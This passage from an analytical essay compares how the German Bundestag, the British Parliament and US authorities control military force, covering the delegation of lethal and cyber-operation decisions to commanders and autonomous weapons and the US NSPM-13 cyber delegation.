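The rule also applies to the defence of a NATO ally, although refusing to help would probably breach the NATO treaty, according to Bundestag Research Services' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025). If Germany is attacked, the Bundestag can declare a "state of defence" by a two-thirds majority with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. That resolution also authorises the use of the armed forces. If the attack is too sudden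 for the responsible bodies to act at once, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack began.

### When the government acts first

On February 26, 2011, during the uprising in Libya, two German military aircraft with armed soldiers on board flew 132 people, 22 of them German, out of the desert town of Nafurah. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before, but the government never asked for a vote. The Greens, then in opposition, took it to court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) settled how the rule works in an emergency:

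- In cases of imminent danger, the government may order a deployment by itself for the time being.
- It must inform the Bundestag immediately and seek approval to continue as soon as possible. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must withdraw the forces, but the refusal does not make the earlier part of the deployment unlawful.
- The court can fully review whether the danger was imminent, based on what the government knew at the time.
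- If the operation ends before the Bundestag could have voted, the government does not need to seek approval afterwards. It must promptly tell the Bundestag why it acted and what happened, normally in writing and to all members.

The Greens therefore lost, although the court agreed the evacuation was the kind of deployment that requires approval. It reasoned that a vote cannot influence an operation that is already over, and that judging its legality is a task for courts. Members can still question ministers, pass resolutions or replace the chancellor. Most German legal scholars who had written on the question thought the Bundestag should vote anyway, and the British committee of 2019 also saw value in a late vote. This view has merit, since a government that expects a vote may be more careful beforehand.

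A vote required by law can still come too late to have much effect. German forces began evacuating people from Kabul on August 16, 2021. The Bundestag approved the operation on August 25, and the last German evacuation flights left the next day.

The German exception is still narrower than the British one. A planned ten-minute air strike doesn't qualify just because it is short, since the government could have asked the Bundestag beforehand. German courts can also review the government's claim that it had no time to ask, whereas British ministers decide for themselves what counts as an emergency.

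### Cyber operations

The German rule depends on whether soldiers become involved in armed hostilities, a test that is hard to apply to an attack on a computer network. According to Bundestag Research Services' *Cyberoperationen der Bundeswehr* (2022), no specific statute governs the German military's cyber operations, and only a fraction of its offensive ones would require the Bundestag's consent. The paper describes a reported 2015 operation, which the government has not confirmed, in which military hackers broke into an Afghan mobile phone company's systems to find information about a kidnapped aid worker. Such an operation intrudes on a foreign company without causing physical damage.

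The Bundestag's defence committee held a hearing on these questions on March 15, 2021. The *Stenografisches Protokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2021) records the international lawyer Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg saying that states had not agreed on when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. He thought one could say at most that it does when its physical effects match those of conventional weapons. An operation that shuts down an air defence network for an hour without breaking anything might therefore require no vote, even if it prepares the way for bombers. Heintschel von Heinegg also saw little sense in distinguishing offensive from defensive operations, because an operation meant to stop an attack is often not purely defensive.

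Elmar Padilla, a computer scientist at the Fraunhofer research organisation, told the committee that cyber operations need speed and flexibility, and that a cumbersome process beforehand would remove many of the options they offer. But Padilla also said that attackers must first scout the target and prepare their tools, if necessary in peacetime, and that the tools may stop working if the target's systems change.

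If a cyber operation takes months to prepare, the Bundestag has time to consider it before it is launched. Secrecy is probably the harder problem, since the target would learn from a public debate which weaknesses to fix. A small committee could vote in secret, but most members of the Bundestag would then have no say.

A 2026 bill would give Germany's intelligence agencies powers of sabotage. The 1994 ruling covers the armed forces, so an attack that disabled an enemy's drone factory might require a vote of the Bundestag if soldiers carried it out, but not if intelligence officers did. The government must report matters of special importance to the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, a small group of Bundestag members that already scrutinises the agencies. A duty to report is much weaker than a requirement for prior approval, so a government in a hurry would have a reason to give the job to the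 agencies.

### Forty minutes at sea

Suppose a warship is protecting merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz as part of a multinational mission. At 2 p.m. a swarm of drones approaches. The ship's defences shoot at them automatically, and its uncrewed boats chase and sink the vessels that launched them. The fighting is over by 2:40 p.m. Britain already has equipment for something like this. *UK to contribute drones, jets and warship to multinational mission* lists a destroyer with an air defence system and fast autonomous boats that can help track and defeat threats, though it doesn't say that they would attack without human approval.

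| | House of Commons | Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Can debate the mission and press for limits, but has no legal right to approve it | Must approve the mission if fighting is expected, and can reject it |
| During | Can do nothing | Can do nothing |
| After | Can question ministers, debate the clash or bring down the government | Can do the same, must receive a report, and can end the mission or go to court |

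The main difference between the two parliaments is their role before the fighting starts. In February 2024, the Bundestag approved a naval mission to protect ships in the Red Sea, and four days later the frigate *Hessen* shot down two Houthi drones. The British destroyer HMS *Diamond* also shot down drones and a missile in the Red Sea, but no Commons vote preceded its mission. Westminster Brief's *UK Airstrike* records a minister describing the ship's actions as self-defence. Neither crew could have waited for a parliament to decide, but the German crew was acting on a decision that its parliament had already made. Parliamentary approval did not prevent mistakes, as the *Hessen* had fired two missiles at an American drone by mistake the day before it shot down the Houthi drones, and both failed to hit it.

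Now suppose the German ship was only passing through and had no mandate. Its government could rely on imminent danger. If the ship left the area at once, the deployment would be over, and the government would have to report to the Bundestag but would not need a vote. If the ship stayed where another attack was likely, hostilities would still be expected, and the government would have to seek approval. It might try to avoid this by withdrawing the ship and sending it back later, much as American presidents have treated a series of clashes as separate events. But it would struggle to persuade a court that a second attack in the same waters had left no time to ask the Bundestag.

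The uncrewed boats are a harder case than the air defences because sinking a vessel that launched a drone could widen the war, while shooting down the approaching drone is plainly defence in both countries. The Bundestag cannot add a ban on automatic counterattacks to the government's request, but members of the governing parties can refuse to support the mission until the government includes one. They would first have to know that the boats can attack by themselves. The 2005 act requires the government to list the force's capabilities, but does not specifically require it to say what a weapon may do without human approval. British MPs could demand the same ban, but a minister could send the ship without agreeing to it.

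An automated exchange would also make it harder to write the report afterwards. The German court requires the government to explain the factual and legal considerations behind its decision. Ministers had discussed the risks of the 2011 evacuation for days, but no minister would have weighed such considerations during these 40 minutes. A useful report would therefore have to explain who set the conditions under which the boats could attack, and when they set them.

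## Deciding in advance: delegation and pre-set political guidance

If a warship's uncrewed boats can sink a vessel within forty minutes, any political decision about that attack has to come before the ship sails. Leaders can delegate the decision by giving someone else the authority to make it when the time comes. They can also make part of the decision early by issuing pre-set guidance, such as where the boats may fight and what they may sink.

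A minister who tells an admiral to use good judgement if attacked leaves almost the whole decision to the admiral. If the minister instead allows the boats to fire only on vessels that have just launched a weapon, and only within ten miles of the ship, the minister has made most of the decision and the admiral has to check the facts. Most real orders combine delegation with conditions set in advance. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this combination pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders to use a weapon under carefully prescribed conditions, as Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. The written conditions take the place of the order the president would have given if anyone could have reached him.

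### May a president let a machine start a war?

Deeks's "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" (2024) argues that a country that lets an automated system use force by itself may in effect have delegated to it the decision to start a war. UVA Law's interview with Deeks, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, gives two examples. A nuclear command system might judge for itself that an attack was imminent and launch. A military network might respond to an intrusion by setting off code already hidden in the attacker's equipment, causing physical damage. Deeks argues that a government should check what its own law allows leaders to delegate before adopting such arrangements, but doesn't declare either one unlawful.

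It is unclear under American law whether a president could delegate authority to a computer program. Under the general statute on delegation, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 3—The President*, a president may hand a function to the head of a department or agency, or to an official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. The president must make the delegation in writing and publish it, can attach conditions or revoke it at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does. A computer program is not an official, so a president could hardly rely on this statute to delegate to one. But the statute leaves intact any inherent right to delegate that presidents have, and Feaver and Geers point out that presidents never published their nuclear delegations.

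A president's lawyers could also reply that he has delegated nothing, because an automatic response is a conditional order and he made the decision when he approved the condition. But the arrangement resembles delegation more closely as the condition requires more judgement. The lawyers' argument is convincing if the condition is a plain physical event, such as a missile coming within five miles of a ship. It is much less convincing if the condition is that an attack seems "imminent", a word that lawyers and intelligence officers can argue about for weeks.

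Automation can't give a president a power he lacks. If he needs a vote of Congress to bomb another country's ports, he also needs one to approve software that will bomb them in certain circumstances. If he makes the decision when he approves the software's settings, that seems to be the time to consult Congress, perhaps months before anyone fires.

Congress could pass a law allowing such a response, but how much of its power it can delegate is also disputed. *Delegating War Powers*, by the law professors Michael Ramsey and Matthew Waxman, shows that before the Cold War Congress rarely gave presidents discretion to start a war, and then only narrowly. Since the 1960s, every major American war has rested on a broad grant of that discretion. Courts have required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the president, an easy test to meet, though several Supreme Court justices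 have wanted a stricter one. The paper concludes that history supports neither an especially free power to delegate war powers nor a complete ban on delegating them. With an automated response, the authority would pass from Congress to the president and then to software, which would apply a principle that Congress wrote for a person.

### Delegations that Congress cannot see

Deeks's *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024), in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, examines what happens when presidents delegate these powers to subordinates. Voters find it harder to know whom to blame. The subordinate may not act as the president would have wanted, and junior officials are usually less alert to other foreign policy developments. Delegating below the secretary of defense also shifts control over war from civilians to the military.

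These are the ordinary principal-agent problems that Feaver describes, except that the principals may not know what they have delegated. Many of these delegations are classified, and Deeks finds that Congress does not know the full range of them and that even presidents may not. A new president could therefore inherit a standing permission to use force without having read it. Deeks proposes ways for Congress and the president to make delegations more visible and structured, and asks whether Congress could at least require the president to report them, even if it is not allowed to limit them.

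A report would help most if it included the conditions for using the authority as well as the name of the person who holds it. With AI, even that might not be enough. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses Deeks's image of one opaque box inside another, in which software that is hard to understand sits within the usual secrecy of national security. A senator with the right clearance could read every condition and still not know how the system judges whether an attack meets them.

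### What the guidance contains

American forces already use execute orders, which could carry such guidance. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes these orders as the written record of the president's intent, which assign responsibilities and set the bounds of acceptable risk. They also explain why the president is using force, so that subordinates can take sensible initiative. Much more of the decision must be spelled out for software, in a form it can check, than for a human officer who can work from a stated purpose.

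In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", an order that commanders would write and sign before deploying an autonomous system. Its nine suggested contents include the permitted missions, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, the weapon's known weaknesses, who is accountable for which behaviour, and what the system must record.

In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, a defence technology executive, give the example of a commander who authorises an autonomous system to operate against enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. The commander sets the boundaries, the rules of engagement, the target characteristics, the confidence thresholds and the procedures for aborting, and the system records everything it does. Wesley and Poynton ask whether this is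 already meaningful human judgement, or whether someone must also click "approve" in the final second.

A fuller version of that order might look like this. The wording is invented.

| Clause | Possible wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Keep the enemy brigade from reaching the river | Whether to attack if the brigade turns back |
| Area | A marked zone 10 km by 10 km | Who else may enter the zone |
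| Duration | 60 minutes from launch | What may change within the hour |
| Target class | Enemy tanks and armoured carriers | How the software knows whose they are |
| Confidence level | At least 95 percent | Whether conditions resemble those in testing |
| Casualty limit | No attack expected to kill a civilian | How the system detects people nearby |
| Ask again if | There are more vehicles than expected, or people on foot | What to do if nobody answers |
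| Stop if | A recall order arrives, the hour ends, or contact is lost for ten minutes | Whether the enemy can cause this by jamming |

Political leaders would probably set only the outer limits, such as the maximum duration and the permitted kinds of target, and let commanders decide the details of each mission within them.

The confidence level seems the most precise clause and is probably the easiest to misunderstand. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels the enemy set out as a decoy. The percentage describes how well the image fits the software's model, which may not match the battlefield.

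Even an accurate system can be wrong often if real targets are rare. Wesley and Poynton cite experimental algorithms that were right about 98.8 percent of the time on recognition tasks. Suppose that a system with this accuracy, for tanks and for everything else, examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy tanks:

> tanks correctly flagged = 20 × 0.988 ≈ 20
>
> other vehicles wrongly flagged = 980 × 0.012 ≈ 12

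More than a third of the vehicles the software flags would not be tanks. In a desert with no traffic, it would make hardly any such mistakes. A minister who approves a confidence level therefore also needs to ask what else will be in the area.

### Three surprises in one hour

Suppose that twenty minutes into Wesley and Poynton's hour, refugees enter the zone on foot and on tractors. The limits on area and duration still hold, but they do not protect people inside the zone. The target clause protects the refugees only if the software can tell a tractor from an armoured carrier. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that machine-learning systems can fail unpredictably and without warning in conditions unlike their training data. The target clause also does not protect a family walking beside a real tank. A casualty limit would, but only if the system could detect people and make a new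 estimate before each attack, because the commander's original estimate assumed an empty zone.

A human observer might not do better. In April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a refugee convoy in Kosovo, killing around 70 people, because the pilots mistook it for a military column.

Next, suppose that some of the tank crews stop and climb out with their hands up. The law of war forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, but their tanks still meet the set limits on area, time and target type. They may even meet the required confidence level more easily, since a stationary tank in the open is easier to recognise. Unless the rules of engagement include a test for surrender that the software can apply, the attack can be stopped only through the abort procedure, which requires someone to be watching and able to reach the weapon.

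The commander could add a surrender signal, such as a turret turned to the rear. But by several accounts, Iraqi tanks approached the Saudi town of Khafji in January 1991 with their turrets reversed and then opened fire.

Finally, suppose that a neighbouring country sends an armoured column into the zone to evacuate its citizens, and that it uses the same Soviet-designed tanks as the enemy. This case would worry a president most, because a few minutes of firing could bring another country into the war. The column meets every physical description in the order, but whether its tanks belong to the enemy is a political fact that a camera may be unable to detect. Such arrivals do happen. In June 1999 a Russian column drove from Bosnia to the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, ahead of the NATO troops who were about to enter.

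The instruction to ask again if there are more vehicles than expected would catch this case without needing to recognise a flag. If the staff expected 30 tanks and the sensors count 45, the attack pauses. Clauses like this one, and the limits on area, time and number of weapons, are the most dependable because they require little interpretation. But they mostly limit the damage a mistake can do rather than prevent the mistake.

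### Why leaders might decide early

Deciding early gives leaders time to think. Devitt suggests that commanders rehearse with fast systems in slow-motion simulations, with lawyers and engineers present, so that they can question each choice before approving it. A minister could attend a few of these rehearsals to see what a draft limit permits. The order in the table, for example, might look cautious until a simulated weapon destroyed a neighbour's tanks. Deciding early also has risks, since people may take less care over hypothetical deaths than over real ones, and signing the document could become a formality.

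Limits set in advance also stay the same however tired the crew is. Wesley and Poynton describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the system has found. Such an operator contributes little judgement and may act out of fear or anger. But consistency also spreads mistakes, because if a staff officer enters the wrong boundary, every weapon in the operation will use it.

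Written guidance also leaves a record, so investigators can compare what the minister approved with what the weapon did. That is hard to do if a leader gave a verbal order during a crisis. Rejecting such systems altogether would still be a moral choice. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that humans must bear the responsibility for using force, but that refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also be a failure of responsibility.

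### Where advance guidance fails

No directive written in advance can anticipate everything, and medicine provides some evidence of how serious this problem is. Devitt modelled the advance control directive on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. These documents have existed since the 1970s, and plenty of evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held beforehand are rarely detailed enough to cover what happens. Advance control directives face the same difficulty, because war is at least as unpredictable as illness and the enemy tries to make it more so.

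One reply is that guidance doesn't have to foresee every event if the weapon stops whenever it meets something unforeseen. Devitt notes that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, which nobody can do with a patient's illness. But the weapon must first detect that the situation is unfamiliar, which Devitt describes as very hard and perhaps impossible. A weapon that stops too readily is also of little use to the people it is supposed to protect.

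The enemy may also learn the limits. If a weapon will not fire within 200 metres of a hospital, the enemy will park tanks beside hospitals. Feaver and Geers describe a trade-off in which revealing part of the policy helps to deter an attack, but revealing too much shows the enemy how to defeat it. A government could publish the general rule and the name of the office responsible, but keep the thresholds secret and change them occasionally. Some limits are worth keeping even when the enemy exploits them. The law of war requires the protection of hospitals, and a human crew would face the same problem.

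Leaders may find it hard to reverse guidance they set in advance. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines heads of state who show toughness in negotiations by encoding stricter defence policies directly into their drones. When they later want to reverse the policies, doing so is technically difficult and makes them look weak to voters. This is a speculative scenario about the end of humanity, but the political pressures in it are familiar. Feaver and Geers similarly doubt that a president could easily recover delegated authority in a fast-moving crisis, even with communications restored.

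If a permission has an expiry date, a president can back down by letting it lapse, without announcing a retreat. But an expiry date doesn't help a leader who wants to be bound. A threat to respond automatically deters partly because the enemy believes nobody can call it off, so an expiry date or a recall order weakens the threat. Leaders have to decide how much deterrence to give up to keep the option of changing their minds.

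The hardest objection to answer is that a machine can neither read intentions nor refuse an order. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, recounts a scenario in which an Estonian soldier on the snowy border with Russia trips and accidentally fires a rifle, and an armed Russian robot records the shots. A Russian soldier standing there might have seen the man fall. Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, argues more generally that machines may be unable to reproduce every dimension of a human decision, and that people may not want them to.

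Refusal has mattered at the highest levels of command. When the Russian column reached Pristina, the American general commanding NATO's forces wanted to block the runways. Michael Jackson, the British general on the ground, refused, saying he would not start a third world war. Governments then settled the dispute by negotiation. Software that enforced the American general's instructions would have given them less time to negotiate.

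Wesley and Poynton reply that fear isn't conscience, and that a deadly mistake is no better because a person made it. They are right about mistakes of recognition. People can also refuse at an earlier stage, since a lawyer can decline to approve the order and a commander can decline to launch. But neither can refuse because of something that only becomes visible later, as in Jackson's case. The best response is to limit automatic action to cases where intentions hardly matter, such as stopping an incoming missile, and to let a person decide whether to sink the vessel that launched it.

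### When advance guidance counts as political control

Guidance set in advance can give a political leader real control if the leader actually made the important choices and can still change them. Signing a document isn't enough. In practice, real control requires four things.

Guidance should be specific enough that the leader can name cases it permits and cases it forbids. An order to "respond appropriately to aggression" is too vague for that. The leader also needs honest information. Devitt compares this to a patient's informed consent, since a commander who sees only the facts that suit someone else's agenda hasn't freely approved the result. The same is true of a minister who has never heard the weapon's error rate. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), a set of recommendations to the Australian government, Deeks advises officials to urge senior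 leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate force to autonomous systems, and by what standards.

**Short validity.** A permission should expire before the facts behind it are likely to change. For a weapon that is out of contact, planners can estimate the limit from how soon somebody new could arrive:

> longest safe duration = distance to the nearest outsider ÷ speed of travel

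If a neighbour's tanks are 30 kilometres from the zone and can travel at 40 kilometres an hour, they could arrive in 45 minutes. Refugees two kilometres away, walking at four kilometres an hour, could arrive in 30 minutes, which would make Wesley and Poynton's hour twice as long as it should be. Standing rules for a fleet can last for months because they cover more predictable events, but a new president or defence secretary should have to approve them again.

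Somebody has to review the record against the guidance and tell the leader about near misses as well as disasters. In the same recommendations, Deeks wants governments to be open about how they investigate AI errors in the field, possibly using reviews of civilian casualties as a model. Review comes too late, though, if an automatic response has already started a war.

To recall a delegated permission, the leader needs the authority to withdraw it and a communications link that still works when the enemy is trying to break it. If recall isn't possible, as is likely with weapons built to work without communications, the other limits have to be tighter, with a smaller area, fewer weapons and an expiry time measured in minutes.

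The guidance for a ship's missile defences can meet all four conditions, but a standing permission to strike back at another country's territory whenever software detects an attack would probably meet none. A president who signed such a permission would have handed over the decision to go to war, however carefully lawyers had drafted it.

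## Delegated authority in practice: US cyber operations

American cyber operations are the best documented case of political leaders delegating authority so that the military could act faster. In 2012 the White House wanted agencies to agree on an operation before anyone carried it out, and many proposals went to the president. In 2018 President Trump let the defence secretary approve many operations instead. Officials and members of Congress have argued about the change ever since, often in public, although the document that made it is still secret.

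### From consensus to delegation

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012. It was also secret, but newspapers published it the next year after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked it. It mainly governed operations that disrupt or damage a network, rather than those that only collect information. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) describes a process that required consensus among agencies including the Defense and State departments. If they disagreed, the proposal went up through the National Security Council.

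The directive required the president's approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to US foreign policy. Breaking into a computer in another country can easily upset that country's government, so a cautious official could justify sending many operations to the president.

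Directive 20 made an exception for emergencies. If an attack was under way or imminent and there was no time to ask the president, the defence secretary could order a defensive response, provided it was meant to be non-lethal and was unlikely to have significant consequences. The slow process therefore mostly delayed operations whose timing the United States could choose.

In 2016, Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, planned to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers around the world, including some in friendly countries. The Pentagon wanted to go ahead without telling the host governments, but the State Department, the CIA and the FBI wanted to warn them first. The operation began that November, after the United States had notified some of the host governments.

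John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote that the process was "frozen solid", according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*. He blamed other agencies for wanting a stranglehold on the Pentagon. But he also wrote that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House, so the dispute was partly over who would be in charge.

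National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 replaced the directive in August 2018. The Pentagon's top lawyer later said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Lin adds that whoever receives the authority can also make the coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. A military official said in 2018 that some things would always stay with the president, and that leaders would decide what to delegate by discussing the risks in a particular mission area.

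The president can approve a kind of mission once, and the Pentagon can then approve the individual operations within it. Suppose Russian hackers are using a server in a third country without its government's knowledge. Under the old process, the State Department could hold up an operation against the server until the agencies agreed whether to tell that government. Under the new one, according to a Washington Post report that Lin cites, the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing.

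Former officials dispute how much freedom this gave the Pentagon. Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's White House, told CyberScoop that the memorandum contained checks and gave the Pentagon no unilateral authority. The public cannot judge this without seeing the memorandum's text.

### Defending forward

The Pentagon wanted this freedom partly because it had changed its strategy. In its 2018 cyber strategy, it promised to "defend forward", meaning it would disrupt attacks at their source abroad before they reached American networks. Cyber Command's related idea of persistent engagement is that rival states are in contact in cyberspace every day, so the United States should contest their activity continuously instead of waiting for a large attack and threatening to punish it.

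In some of these missions, known as "hunt forward", American teams look for hackers on the networks of countries that have invited them. Cyber Command conducted more than two dozen in 2025, according to the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). Other missions involve entering a rival's network without permission. These are riskier because the access needed to spy on a network is often enough to sabotage it, and a government that finds American code in its power grid can't easily tell whether it is there for spying or sabotage.

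Continuous engagement is hard to carry out if several agencies must clear each operation. But it can also escalate a conflict without any leader deciding to escalate, because an adversary may see many minor intrusions together as preparation for war.

The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's electric grid. Two officials told the newspaper they believed President Trump had not been briefed in any detail. Others described a reluctance to tell him much, in case he cancelled the operations or mentioned them to foreign officials. Trump said the story was untrue. If the officials were right, subordinates used authority delegated for the sake of speed to keep the president out of a decision he had plenty of time to make.

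### What Congress added

The defence act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed in the same month that Memorandum 13 took effect, removed another source of delay. Under American law, a secret operation abroad generally counts as covert action if the government means to hide its own role. The president must approve covert action in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether military hacking qualified, and the act declared that it did.

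DefenseScoop (2025) credits this change with letting Cyber Command make critical preparations outside of open conflict. The change also meant that such an operation no longer needed a finding signed by the president.

Another clause applies to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If one of them is waging an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace, including attempts to influence elections, the National Command Authority may authorise Cyber Command to take proportionate action in foreign networks. "National Command Authority" is an old term for the president and the defence secretary, so the clause leaves some doubt about whether the secretary could authorise such action alone.

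This is narrower than Congress's 2001 authorization for the use of force, because it names the countries and the conduct that triggers it. But it has no expiry date, and the executive branch decides whether a campaign of attacks is under way.

In return, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Congress had created this rule the year before and extended it to action against the four countries. The Pentagon also briefs the committees every quarter. Whether an operation counts as sensitive now depends largely on the Pentagon's own ratings of the risk of retaliation, unintended damage, detection or lost intelligence. An official who underestimates these risks could therefore also exempt the operation from the 48-hour notice.

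### The fight over the memorandum

Congress had widened the military's authority but could not read the rules for using it. In February 2019, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and one of its subcommittees wrote to Trump asking for the memorandum. They still did not have it by December, when Congress used the next defence act to require the memorandum and a yearly report on named cyber operations. MeriTalk quotes Jim Langevin, a Democrat who signed the letter, as saying that the administration took more than 17 months to provide the documents Congress needed for oversight.

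After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. This is meaningful evidence in the memorandum's favour, since he had spent a year fighting the White House over it. But he also asked for better measures of success than the number of operations, and during the delay Cyber Command had already acted against targets in Russia and Iran.

The Biden administration began reviewing the memorandum in early 2022. Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, argued that speed was only one consideration. An operation might violate a friendly country's sovereignty or set a precedent for other states, so he wanted the more disruptive and diplomatically risky operations to get broader, more senior review. Gary Corn, a former Cyber Command lawyer, replied that requiring the National Security Council to decide case by case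 would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Some of the strongest objections to the review came from Congress. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent, led the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber strategy. According to SC Media, they wrote to Biden that weakening the memorandum would signal an unwillingness to use offensive cyber weapons and so undermine deterrence. This argument is weak, because an enemy who can't read the memorandum is more likely to judge American resolve by what Cyber Command does. Gallagher's warning against adding reviews during an operation was more convincing, because they could ruin the operation.

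The resulting change was modest. According to the Washington Post report, the Pentagon would have to tell the White House and the State Department why it was proceeding over an objection. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware* describes this as widening their oversight. Press reports that November said the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. In Feaver's principal-agent terms, the White House had improved its monitoring but had not taken back the decision.

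The delegation still seems to be in force in late 2026, though its exact terms are unclear. In April 2025 Cyber Command's acting chief, William Hartman, described Memorandum 13 to senators as a working process, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four unnamed people as saying the White House planned to re-examine the memorandum. Rudd, who now leads Cyber Command, says the March 2026 national cyber strategy gives the command "additional operational latitude". Much of the plan for carrying out that strategy is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* A legal analysis in September 2026 referred to Memorandum 13 "and successor policies",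 so the rules may have changed in ways the government hasn't announced.

Few civilians take part in these decisions. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary who supervises the Pentagon's cyber policy, explains in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026) that her authority over Cyber Command covers matters such as its organisation and equipment but not its operations. The chain of command for operations runs from the president to the defence secretary to the general in charge. If the president has delegated a decision, the defence secretary may be the only civilian left in the chain to make it.

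### Private companies and a different legal basis

On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that lets private American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. It resembles Memorandum 13 in some ways but rests on law enforcement authority rather than military authority. Two officials run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Its operations do not need the defence secretary's approval, although the Pentagon helps check that they don't interfere with other operations.

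Hacking into a computer is normally a federal crime. The law exempts authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The White House programme appears to rely on that exemption by placing each company under such an agency's direction. No court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a private company.

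The White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), requires the two directors to review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that goes beyond the approved limits, for example by accessing a computer in the United States, must stop and report it. The directors had until October 11 to write detailed procedures.

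On paper, then, a contractor pursuing a fraud gang faces a stricter requirement for case-by-case approval than the military does under a presidential delegation. The difference makes sense because the companies are new to this work and can be sued. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that firms able to act at scale will accept such poorly defined legal risks.

The programme could still affect relations between states. The memorandum presumes that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and it excludes only groups that are part of a government or "wholly" under its direction. A Russian gang that mostly steals for itself but sometimes works for Russian intelligence could therefore remain a permissible target. Two law enforcement officials might then approve an operation that Moscow regarded as an attack on its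 own hackers.

### What the public record shows

Hartman told senators that Memorandum 13 had increased the military's ability to carry out cyber operations "tenfold". He gave no starting figure, so the increase could have been from five operations to fifty or from 500 to 5,000. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 25 percent higher than in 2024. More than 8,000 missions a year is roughly 22 a day. Rudd did not break the total down, so it may consist largely of defensive work that would not warrant a president's review.

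A few operations have become public through press reports or official statements.

| Date | Target | Reported effect | President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | A Russian company that ran online influence campaigns | Lost internet access around the US midterm elections | Trump later said he had authorised it |
| June 2019 | A database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers | Wiped | Trump reportedly approved it |
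| Autumn 2020 | TrickBot, a criminal network of hijacked computers | Disrupted for a short time | Not public |
| January 2026 | Venezuela, during the capture of Nicolás Maduro | Possibly power cuts | Trump ordered the raid |

Trump attributed the blackout in Venezuela to a cyberattack, but the effect of the cyber operation is uncertain. Experts cited in *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) thought the physical attacks alone could explain the blackout.

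None of these operations is known to have set off a wider conflict. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit a major Saudi oil plant, and the United States blamed Iran, but no public evidence links that attack to the wiped database. There is also some reason to expect restraint. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with similar effects.

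The calm record is still weak evidence that delegation is safe. Trump seems to have approved at least two of the four operations himself, and cyber effects in Venezuela were part of a raid he had ordered, so these cases are little evidence of what happens when the secretary decides alone. If the riskiest operations stay with the president, as officials say, the delegated ones should cause less trouble. Their good record would then suggest that leaders sorted operations well by risk, but not that they could safely delegate more. Secrecy also hides near misses, since a foreign government might retaliate in secret and Washington might not disclose it.

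Lin and Schneider disagree about how serious the danger of escalation is, but both want the government to state more clearly what the Pentagon may do by itself. Lin proposes requiring the president's explicit approval for any operation that might affect an enemy's nuclear command system. The government could publish that rule without revealing any target or technique, and doing so might reassure other nuclear powers.

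### More operations than people can review

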